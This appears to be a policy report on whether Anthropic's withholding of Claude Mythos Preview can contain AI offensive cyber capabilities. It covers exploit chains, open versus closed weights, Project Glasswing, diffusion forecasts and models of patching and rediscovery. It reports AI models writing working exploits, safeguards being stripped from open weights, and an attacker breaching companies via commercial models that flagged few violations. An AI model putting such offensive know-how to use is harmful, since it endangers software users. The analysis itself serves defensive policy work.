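# Can One AI Developer's Restraint Contain Offensive Cyber Capabilities?

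## What Anthropic withheld, and what containment could mean

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. In testing, the model had found serious flaws in widely used software and written working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to about fifty organisations that make or maintain important software, and warned that models with similar abilities would soon be common. If other developers are about to reach the same capability, it is unclear what one developer achieves by withholding its own model.

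### How an attack on software works

Large programs contain mistakes, and a few of these are vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone make the software do what its owner does not intend. For example, a server might set aside memory for a message of a certain length but never check the message's length. A longer message then spills into memory that the program uses for something else, and the program probably crashes. To do more than crash it, an attacker has to shape the message so that the spill changes the program's behaviour in a useful way. An exploit is code or input that does this.

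Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are different skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the usual "proof of concept" shows only that someone can trigger a bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

An attacker often needs more than one vulnerability. Operating systems randomize where their code and data sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what they will overwrite. A second vulnerability that leaks the contents of memory can reveal those locations. An exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities in this way. Browsers also confine a web page's code to a sandbox, so that an attacker who takes over one tab does not automatically control the computer.

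The exploit must also reach its target. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, divides an attack into four stages. In the survey, the attacker looks for weak points. In delivery, the attacker gets into a position to use one, perhaps through an email attachment or an exposed online service. In the breach, the attacker uses the exploit to gain unauthorised access. In the last stage, "affect", the attacker carries out the attack's goal, such as copying files, moving money or stopping a business. A model that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits mainly helps with the breach. Many attackers don't need that help, because they can guess a weak password or use an off-the-shelf tool.

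Much of a vulnerability's value depends on timing. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix yet, often because the maker does not know about it. In 2016 the NCSC reported that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds and were used by the more capable and better-funded attackers. An N-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known or already fixed, but still present on machines that have not been updated. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic post with most of the technical findings, argues that N-days are in some ways more dangerous, because an attacker can learn from the fix where the flaw was.

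The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its reaching users. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, has drawn attention to an earlier delay, which Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap". During this delay, the maker of a component has a fix ready, but the companies that build on the component have not yet put the fix into their own products. Willis writes that for a phone's user, the vulnerability is fixed only when the update is on the phone. Finding a flaw first therefore does little for a defender until many other people have acted.

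### Closed and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. People can use a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor use and limit or withdraw access. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

Open-weight and closed models differ most when something goes wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model far more easily than from a closed one, for instance by training it further on harmful examples, and nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual misusers but does little against a determined group that already has the files. Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. According to the report, there were no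 known confirmed thefts as of December 2025, but AI data centres were unlikely to hold off the best-resourced attackers.

### What Anthropic reported

Carlini and colleagues tested the model with a simple harness, the software that gives a model tools, splits up its work and checks its results. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it work. Many copies of the model ran at once on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

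The most widely reported finding was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that is often used for firewalls. Mistakes in how it handled network traffic let a remote attacker crash the machine but not take it over. About a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Linux runs most of the world's servers. In nearly a dozen cases, the model chained together two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine. An attacker must already have access to the machine to use such a chain. The model also found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from outside, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because of the kernel's layered defences. In FreeBSD,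 another operating system, however, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and, with no human help after the initial request, wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of any server running a particular file-sharing service.

Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes a formal version of this test with 250 trials. They started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and ran in a copy of the browser's engine without its sandbox or other outer defences. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and across the trials with and without them it used four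 distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use one. The improvement is therefore real, but the count of 181 overstates how many separate ways into Firefox the model found, and none of the exploits would have taken over a user's computer on its own. In other work, the model did contribute to a chain of exploits that starts from a web page and reaches the operating system's core, with Anthropic's researchers working alongside it on the later steps.

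Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model for these skills, which came with general improvement in coding, reasoning and working alone. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training were also able to use it. They asked it in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete exploit by morning.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, so Anthropic described only a handful and published cryptographic fingerprints of others, so that it could later prove it already had the files. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The System Card also reports tests by outside groups on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first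 model to complete a range that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. That range had no active defenders, and the model failed on another that imitated industrial control equipment.

More evidence was available by June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's lead in finding vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from it, and the surge of discoveries elsewhere could partly reflect a sudden increase in the money spent on looking.

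Exploit development is therefore the larger part of what Anthropic held back. Cheng and colleagues confirm that this skill, along with the ability to assemble complete attacks, was a main reason for the limited release. Withholding it also hurts defenders. Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unusable after reading the source code, and only the working exploit showed how urgent it was.

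### Whom Project Glasswing admitted, and why

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic opened a programme that gave outsiders access under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device maker Apple, the chip designers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

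The selection of members follows from the purpose. A fix in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, so a few dozen members can cover much of the world's software. But the selection leaves gaps. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, observes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved.

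Anthropic argues that security tools have tended to help defenders in the end, even those that first alarmed people, such as the programs that bombard software with random input to find crashes. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models, but fear that attackers could gain the advantage in the meantime. Giving defenders early access is meant to get the most important systems repaired before similar models spread. The System Card states that Anthropic's internal safety policy did not require the company to limit access in this way. Anthropic eventually aimed to release models of this class widely, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

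### Forms of restraint

Restraint here means a developer's choice to withhold, delay, restrict or safeguard a capability it could release. It can begin in training. When training Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released to the public about a week after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic experimented with reducing cyber skills while leaving other skills alone. But if cyber skills come with general coding ability, a company that sells a programming assistant will find them hard to leave out.

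A developer can also decline to release a model at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, counts only one precedent, OpenAI's GPT-2, and notes that OpenAI withheld it out of general caution rather than because of a specific danger. A withheld model's capabilities still exist. The developer's staff keep using the model, and thieves may want the weights.

Admitting vetted users is a looser arrangement, and how loose depends on the vetting. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* proposes openly promoting low-risk cyber capabilities, managing the distribution of medium-risk ones, and applying "Deny by Default" to the highest-risk ones, with access for select defenders only. Glasswing is close to "Deny by Default." According to Lawfare, OpenAI has argued for broader distribution with graduated safeguards.

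Classifiers are programs that monitor what users ask a model and what it answers, and can block an exchange. They let a developer serve the general public and still refuse some requests. They are hard to apply to cyber security because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. The System Card distinguishes three kinds of use. Some uses, such as writing a computer worm, are almost never innocent. Exploit development is sometimes legitimate, and vulnerability detection usually is. Anthropic monitored all three for Glasswing's members but blocked none. For general releases, it planned to block the first kind and most exploit development, with a verification programme for security professionals who need more access.

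Finally, a developer can wait, or release a model to progressively larger groups. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time. Vetting and classifiers work only while the developer runs the service, so a company that publishes its weights has to exercise any restraint before publication.

### Three meanings of "contained"

Whether any of this contains the capability depends on what "contain" means. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes controlled access, limited control and proliferated models. A similar division from the attacker's point of view gives three questions.

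Containment might mean denial, in which hostile actors never get the capability. One developer could achieve that only if nobody stole or copied its model and no other developer ever released an equivalent without effective safeguards. A single open-weight model of the same ability would end denial permanently. Anthropic never claimed to offer denial, and predicted in its launch announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In late May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to be widely available within six to twelve months, between late November 2026 and May 2027. This report tests that forecast in its sections on the case that rivals will reach the capability regardless, how far behind they are, and how they reach it.

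Containment might instead mean delaying when hostile actors get the capability. The lag is the time between one model showing a capability and another model, usually open-weight, matching it. A vulnerability is closed in time if finding it, fixing it and getting the fix installed together take less than the lag. Project Zero's policy allows makers 90 days for a fix and users another 30 to adopt it, or about four months in total, so a six-month lag leaves defenders two months to find the flaw and a three-month lag leaves them none. Publishing fixes also turns zero-days into N-days, so a burst of fixes creates new openings on machines whose owners are slow to update. Whether restraint gives defenders useful time depends on how these times compare with the lag. The figures are in the sections on what defenders did with the head start and on whether wider access has led to more harm.

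Containment might also mean supervision, in which hostile actors can use the capability only through a service whose developer watches them and can cut them off. Unlike denial, supervision can survive a wide release. But a criminal whom one company bans will try the next, so supervision works only as long as every developer with a comparable model keeps the weights closed and the safeguards working. One company's restraint cannot ensure that, because it also depends on whether other developers hold back and on the outcome of the dispute between those who want open access and those who want rules that bind every developer. Supervision is the kind of containment that matters most once several developers have the capability.

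## The case that rivals will get there regardless

Many observers expect another developer to put an end to denial, whatever Anthropic does. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Hacking skill comes largely from general progress in coding and reasoning. Carlini and colleagues call Mythos Preview's abilities "a downstream consequence" of such progress.
2. Several developers are close together on that path. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an article in an online journal of law and security policy, expects OpenAI and Google to develop similar capabilities, and adds that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months.
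3. At least one developer will release such a model without lasting controls. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes this happening. After OpenAI began limiting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders, writes Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, other companies released open-weight models "only a few months behind the frontier".
4. So no single developer decides who ends up with the capability. As Just Security puts it, "restricting release only buys time".

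It is fairly easy to see that the conclusion follows from the premises, but harder to tell whether the premises are true. Even people who accept the whole argument disagree about what a developer should do.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic made much of this argument itself in its launch announcement, where it predicted that these capabilities would spread and warned that they might go "beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Just Security reaches a similar view and adds that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, which is a separate problem from what rivals build.

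Tom Uren, who writes a cyber security newsletter, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He argues that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer.

Uren offers two main pieces of evidence. The first is an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. The model did about as well as the leading American models of late 2025 on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The second is a report by OALABS Research on a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks the man could now do this with a model running on his own machine.

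Both examples concern ordinary hacking. Uren accepts that open-weight models cannot yet run whole campaigns on their own, and Kimi 2.5 lagged at the very skill that Anthropic withheld. The evidence shows that attackers already have a good deal of help, but the claim about Mythos-level models depends on the trend continuing. The Addis Ababa case shows a problem with supervising models rather than with denying access to them. The attacker used two closed models, not open-weight ones, and their developers could watch what he did, but the models flagged a total of ten violations in more than a thousand sessions.

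Uren also relies on the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 22 June 2026, six of their officials signed a call to action, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They also warned that AI was lowering barriers for malicious actors and shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation.

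The agencies' statement is good evidence that they expect attackers to gain soon, but it doesn't support Uren's claim that they believe nobody can limit these capabilities to benign users any longer. The signatories never mention open-weight models, release decisions or access to models. They advise business leaders to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents, which would be sensible whether or not developers could slow the spread.

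### Is hacking skill a by-product?

The first premise matters because if hacking skill required special training, companies could leave that training out. Anthropic's reason for thinking that none is needed is plausible: a model that understands a flaw well enough to repair it has most of what it needs to exploit it. But Carlini and colleagues report only that Anthropic did not set out to train for hacking, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that isolates the cause. Opus 4.7, whose cyber skills Anthropic tried to reduce in training, suggests that coding skill can improve without hacking skill. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, a repost of the launch announcement, describes better results than Opus 4.6 across a range of benchmarks, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the new model was about as good as the old one on cyber tasks. Anthropic's efforts may have worked, but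 Opus 4.7 was also a much smaller step than Mythos Preview, and its cyber skill might not have improved even without them.

The best test so far comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a mass of text practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's documentation, states that Z.ai put "vulnerability discovery data and environments into the training mix". Z.ai expected the model to get better at finding flaws, but was surprised by how quickly the skill kept growing and by the model's new ability to plan complete exploit chains.

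The model card that accompanies the weights, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives scores for several models, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Z.ai ran most of the tests itself.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
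| CyberGym | Confirming a vulnerability by triggering a fault | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working exploit | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym | Exploitation tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 70 |

Between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, coding and hacking improved together, as Anthropic's account would predict. But Z.ai trained both models, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Kimi K3 is more informative because it matches GLM-5.3 on both coding tests but falls far behind on both exploitation tests. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the American and British AI safety institutes found the same weakness when they tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks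 on average.

So two models can be equally good at programming, at least on these tests, and still differ widely in how well they write exploits. Z.ai's security training is the obvious explanation, but the two companies' methods surely differ in many other ways, and scores near 90% may hide real differences in coding ability. A proper test would train a second model on the same coding tasks without the security data. Z.ai's documentation describes no such comparison.

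Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 as a general model and included security tasks in the training, so two press accounts that seem to contradict each other are both right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, while KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it was not a dedicated cybersecurity model. The confusion comes from the word "emergent", which Z.ai uses for its model's cyber skill. Anthropic uses the word to mean that it never aimed at the skill, whereas Z.ai aimed at finding vulnerabilities and got more skill at exploiting them than it expected.

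The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. General AI progress probably supplies most of the foundation for offensive cyber capabilities, but deliberate training can add a great deal, so developers have more choice over these capabilities than the argument implies.

Each developer decides separately whether to give its models security training, but others may be able to override that decision. Z.ai more than doubled its exploitation scores without a new base model. In principle, somebody else could download a strong open-weight coding model and add the security training its maker left out. This would take substantial resources. Z.ai needed so many practice environments that it had AI agents build them, and it still relied on a good deal of human work.

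If this is right, the spread of the capability depends on the choices of companies such as Z.ai as well as on technology. Rules, customers and other developers can influence those choices.

### How close the others are, and who will let go

The evidence that developers are close together is fairly good. Britain's AI Security Institute counts both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, and dates both to April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (with a range of three to thirteen months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five), so the ranges overlap. An early internal version of Mythos Preview was roughly level with GPT-5.5.

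However, two careful companies can develop the same capability without giving attackers access to it. OpenAI also limited access. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reports that a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model with fewer guardrails for security work, only to vetted users. Keeping the capability from attackers depends on the least cautious developer that has it, and that developer may be some way behind the leaders.

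Z.ai fits the description, although it took some care. Axios reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners had access and the company strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The weights are now on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, where the model card shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

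So at least one developer is willing to publish a model that it considers dangerous enough to delay. But GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Z.ai lists 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 also completed 247 of the six-hour exploitation tasks, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3. According to the documentation, the gap is widest in exploitation, which is also where GLM-5.3 is improving fastest.

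A little arithmetic shows why one developer's caution counts for so little once several have the capability. Suppose that *n* developers have it, and that each has the same chance *q* of releasing it without lasting controls in any three-month period. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each of six developers has a 20% chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does is 74%, and the average wait for the first release is about four months. If one of the six decides never to release, the chance falls only to 67%, and the average wait grows by about 12 days. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, any one developer can achieve less alone as the number of developers grows.

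Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the developers decide independently. If the holdout's example or pressure halved the other five's chance of releasing, the average wait would be more than seven months. The second is that all six already have the capability. If only one developer has it, its restraint delays the spread until a rival catches up. Anthropic was much closer to this position in April than the inevitability argument suggests.

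### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

Even if the argument is right that the capability will spread, that alone does not show that restraint is pointless, as some people conclude, or that a developer is justified in releasing its own model.

Restraint is pointless only if delay is worthless and restraint has no other good effects, such as making rivals more cautious. Delay would be worthless if defenders did nothing useful in the extra months, or if attackers gained as much from the wait as defenders did. The inevitability argument covers only whether attackers will get the capability, but the value of delay depends on when they get it and what happens in the meantime.

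Release is permissible on these grounds only if it doesn't speed anybody up, which is a hard condition to meet. A public model reaches some attackers earlier than a rival's would have. It also gives competitors outputs they can use to train their own models (distillation), and it may push other companies to release sooner to avoid losing customers. Announcing a model without releasing it can have some of these effects, since rivals learn that the capability is within reach, but it doesn't give them outputs to train on.

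Most of those who predict that these capabilities will spread do not conclude that restraint is pointless. Just Security accepts that restriction only buys time but still calls Glasswing "a promising start". It wants safeguards on every capable model, including Chinese open-source ones, and thinks this will take regulation and negotiation. Anthropic also predicted the spread but still withheld the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) similarly warns that the capabilities are spreading and announces a cybersecurity model for approved defenders.

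Uren comes closest to calling restraint pointless, but the advice is for governments, which Uren thinks should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their systems. One could agree with all of this and still think Anthropic was right to wait. The reasoning also has a gap, because better security takes time to put in place, and someone who wants governments to do this "heavy lift" has a reason to welcome a few more months for it.

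### "If I don't, someone else will"

The idea that a developer may release a model with offensive cyber capabilities rests on an old argument, which philosophers call the argument from replaceability. On this argument, if someone else would do the same thing anyway, my doing it makes no difference to the outcome and so does no harm. I may therefore do it, especially if I gain by it.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973, in a critique of utilitarianism. George, a chemist with a family to support, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, it looks as though George should take the job. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that George's convictions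 are not just one more item to weigh against the others.

Whether or not George should take the job, releasing a model is different. There is only one post, so if George takes it, the zealot can't. But when a developer releases a dangerous model, the rival still releases its own. Attackers then have two models to choose from, and they get the first one sooner than if the developer had held back. A company might reply that a well-supervised service draws customers away from open-weight rivals. That may be true, but a criminal who wants to avoid supervision can still download a rival's model.

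One could also accept that the release makes no difference but deny that this excuses it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit avoids the absurd conclusion that neither did anything wrong by considering what the two do together. If six developers each released a dangerous model because the other five were going to, they would be in a similar position. This argument is about responsibility, though, and doesn't show that one company's restraint would reduce the number of successful attacks.

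A more practical reply is that the prediction can be self-fulfilling. If every developer assumes the others will release, they all will, including those that would have held back had they expected the others to do the same. The argument treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, but each developer's decision affects how much pressure its rivals are under. How much influence one company has is an empirical question. The American companies' example may or may not have contributed to Z.ai's decision to restrict access for two weeks.

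The replaceability argument also depends on how close the substitute is. It is strongest for a developer that arrives late, when equally capable models are already free to download, because withholding one more protects nobody. It is much weaker for the developer that gets there first. For Anthropic in April, "someone else will" meant some months later, perhaps with a less capable model.

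## The case that restraint buys useful time

A developer's restraint could be worthwhile even if everyone has the same offensive capability a year later, provided that defenders remove enough flaws in the meantime. Once people have installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can't use that flaw against them, however good a model the attackers get later.

Anthropic gave roughly this reason in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who heads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months. An unnamed Anthropic official told Axios that attackers had long had the advantage, and that this was an opportunity to give "a shot in the arm to defense". Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version of the model generally available. Without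 Glasswing, the company may therefore have kept the model in-house. That would have held attackers back just as long but left far more flaws unfixed, because defenders would not have had access to the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, and regards the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the closed ones. A closed model on general sale can also give defenders this time, but only while its safeguards stop attackers from using the same capabilities. Withholding the model from general sale removes that dependence.

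### Adaptation buffers

The idea of a useful interval is older than Mythos Preview. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such an interval exists and why it ends. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *f*<sub>h</sub> is the amount of computation that hardware provides for that money, and *f*<sub>a</sub> is the performance that the training methods get out of the computation. Hardware and methods both improve, which has two effects. Any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"). Any given budget also buys better performance (the "performance effect"). In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021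 it cost $5.

A dangerous capability eventually spreads because of the access effect, but the performance effect means that the biggest spenders usually discover it first and have something better by the time others catch up. Pilz and colleagues call the time between discovery and spread a "critical period", and suggest that the leaders use their stronger models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They note that if extra performance stops making a practical difference, the leaders lose much of their advantage, although they can still run more copies of their models. They also warn that some capabilities may favour attackers so heavily that even a better model is little help to defenders.

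*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged more work on adapting society to AI, to complement controls on what AI systems can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the interval the "adaptation buffer". She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

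Toner objects that such a policy has a fixed target. Governments can monitor the most advanced models at any given time, because few organisations can afford to train them. But training a model with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

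Toner would rather use the buffer to make society more resilient. Suggestions for cyber security include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, building the best models into widely used security tools, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this can be done without access to a withheld model, and some of it would help even against undiscovered flaws.

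Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner. Toner opposes indefinite nonproliferation but values the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough, and warns that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3's gains from post-training alone lend some support to this worry.

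### How much could defenders remove?

A simple model helps to show what a lead is worth. Suppose that defenders find and fix a share *r* of all exploitable flaws each month, and that they have a lead of *L* months. The share left at the end is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*L*</sup>

Developers also keep writing new code with new flaws in it. If the new flaws each month amount to a share *n* of the original stock, the total left at the end, again as a share of the original stock, is

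(1 − *r*)<sup>*L*</sup> + (*n*/*r*)[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*L*</sup>]

The values below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that *n* is 2%.

| Share fixed each month | Lead | Left, without new flaws | Left, with new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 months | 59% | 67% |
| 20% | 5 months | 33% | 39% |
| 10% | 12 months | 28% | 43% |
| 20% | 12 months | 7% | 16% |

In this model, doubling the pace of repair reduces the stock of flaws nearly as much in five months as the slower pace does in a year, or slightly more once new flaws are included. Each extra month helps less than the one before. At 10% a month and with no new flaws, the first month removes 10% of the original stock and the twelfth about 3%. With new flaws, the stock never falls below *n*/*r*, which is 20% at the slower pace and 10% at the faster one. Beyond a certain point, then, a longer lead helps little unless developers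 also write safer code.

How much partial repair improves security depends on which flaws an attacker needs. Suppose that 59% of flaws remain, and that each flaw's survival is independent of the others. If any one of three particular flaws would let an attacker into a machine, there is a 93% chance that at least one remains, but if the attacker needs all three for an exploit chain, the chance that all three remain is only 21%. Partial repair therefore does more for systems with several layers of defence, such as browsers, than for a neglected server with many separate ways in.

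The model also assumes that fixing flaws depletes their supply, which researchers have disputed for two decades. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, in which case finding and fixing them may have made the software little safer. *Software Security Economics* similarly found no evidence that the rate of fixes fell over time in three software systems. In a doctoral dissertation, however, Ozment found evidence that the rate of discovery in OpenBSD was falling.

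These studies come from a time when people searched with much weaker tools, so they may show only that people were too slow to make much difference. But even OpenBSD still contained the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found. Assuming a constant *r* is therefore optimistic for large programs that change quickly, and more reasonable for small, stable ones.

### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

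A fix deprives attackers of a flaw only if they would otherwise have found it, which has probability *q*. Suppose the world's software has 10,000 exploitable flaws and attackers with a Mythos-level model would find 500 of them. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they fix about 4,100 in five months. If the two sides search independently, *q* is 5%. Attackers then lose about 205 of their 500 flaws and keep 59%, as in the simple model.

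But the two sides may not search independently, so which flaws defenders fix can matter as much as how fast they fix them. If similar tools lead both sides to similar flaws and *q* is 10%, attackers lose about 410 flaws and keep 18%. Defenders who overlapped with attackers only by chance would have to fix 29% of all flaws each month to have the same effect. If attackers look in different places and *q* is 2%, attackers keep 84%.

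Christopher Cramer (2004) raised this point at the time, objecting in a reply on a security mailing list that Rescorla had assumed the chance of rediscovery was very low, if not zero.

The best-known evidence from before AI tools suggests that the rate of rediscovery is low. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 and calculated what share of the stock other people would find and disclose over different periods. The median was 0.87% in 90 days and 5.76% in a year, and the share over the full 14 years was 40%. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

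Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low overlap. Flaws may be very hard to find, or they may be so plentiful that an attacker who loses one can usually find another. If they are plentiful, fixing any one flaw protects people only modestly, which weakens the head-start argument.

However, the records came from a single source and may not be typical. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that how often zero-days become public isn't quite what worries critics of government stockpiles. The data would miss a second finder who kept quiet. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told reporters that the average life of a zero-day was closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

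Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates. They searched more than 2,600 vulnerability records for flaws that two different parties had reported. In their revised version, 12.7% of vulnerabilities overall met that test, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. But they counted reports to software maintainers, so they too could have missed attackers who told nobody.

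AI tools seem to have made it much more common for different people to find the same bug. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April, Willy Tarreau said that reports to the Linux kernel's security mailing list had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Duplicate reports from different people were also arriving daily, which he said "never happened before". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the creator of Linux on the "enormous duplication" he was complaining about, and cites new kernel documentation saying that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. The project now treats AI-found bugs as public, and Torvalds called them "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

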